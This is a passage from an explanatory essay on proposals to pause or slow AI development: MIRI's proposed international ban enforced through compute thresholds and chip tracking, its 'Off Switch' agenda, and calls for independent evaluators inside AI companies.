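He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead over competitors on safety work. This needs no enforcement agency, and it ends by itself when someone catches up. But it may last only a few months, and it can't provide the lasting restraint that a vulnerable world might need. An international ban could last much longer, but it would carry a greater risk of becoming permanent or requiring a worldwide system of control.

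### Calls to slow AI now

A pause in AI development now would delay the risks of the transition to advanced AI, whereas a post-AI pause would begin after those risks had passed. During the earlier pause, other research would continue, so people could keep improving their defences against asteroids and disease. Deutsch's warning about natural threats therefore applies only weakly to it, although people would have to do that research, and deal with any other new technologies, without advanced AI's help.

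Faster, Please! uses Wildavsky's argument for resilience to oppose a general slowdown. But an AI pause would leave rich countries with the wealth and knowledge they already had.

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how governments could enforce such a ban. MIRI is a nonprofit that thinks human extinction is a likely result of building superintelligence with anything like present methods.

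Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to restrict AI training. The coalition would forbid new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and approve and monitor those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some AI models released in 2025 had already used four or five times the upper limit. People could keep using existing AI systems.

Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking the specialized chips used for training. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also restrict research on AI algorithms, because better algorithms let developers build more capable systems with the same chips.

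Controlling AI chips is more like controlling plutonium than controlling the glass and metal in Bostrom's easy nukes story. A government can monitor large data centres without watching everyone's daily life. Scher and colleagues think the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that further advances could make it less effective. They accept that it would mean giving up some benefits of AI and would create some opportunities for authoritarian control, though they think the present course creates more of these opportunities. They don't believe the political will for it exists yet.

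The coalition would eventually have to include almost everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years.

MIRI's earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), proposes that governments first build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, inspections and technical controls needed to halt AI development on demand. They could then use it if they judged the danger serious enough. The agenda warns that a halt might last for decades, and gives it a medium risk of locking in a bad regime. It assigns the same risk to light regulation, and a high risk to a US race to control AI alone.

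Other proposals aim to slow AI development instead of halting it. In a September 2026 essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Outside evaluators would provide some of the criticism that Deutsch's argument requires, but they could not by themselves stop a company or government that wanted to go faster.

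Inspecting chips would probably be less effective after advanced AI exists, because people might be able to copy a finished system and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. A pause at that point would therefore need either tight control of the copies from the beginning or much more intrusive monitoring later.
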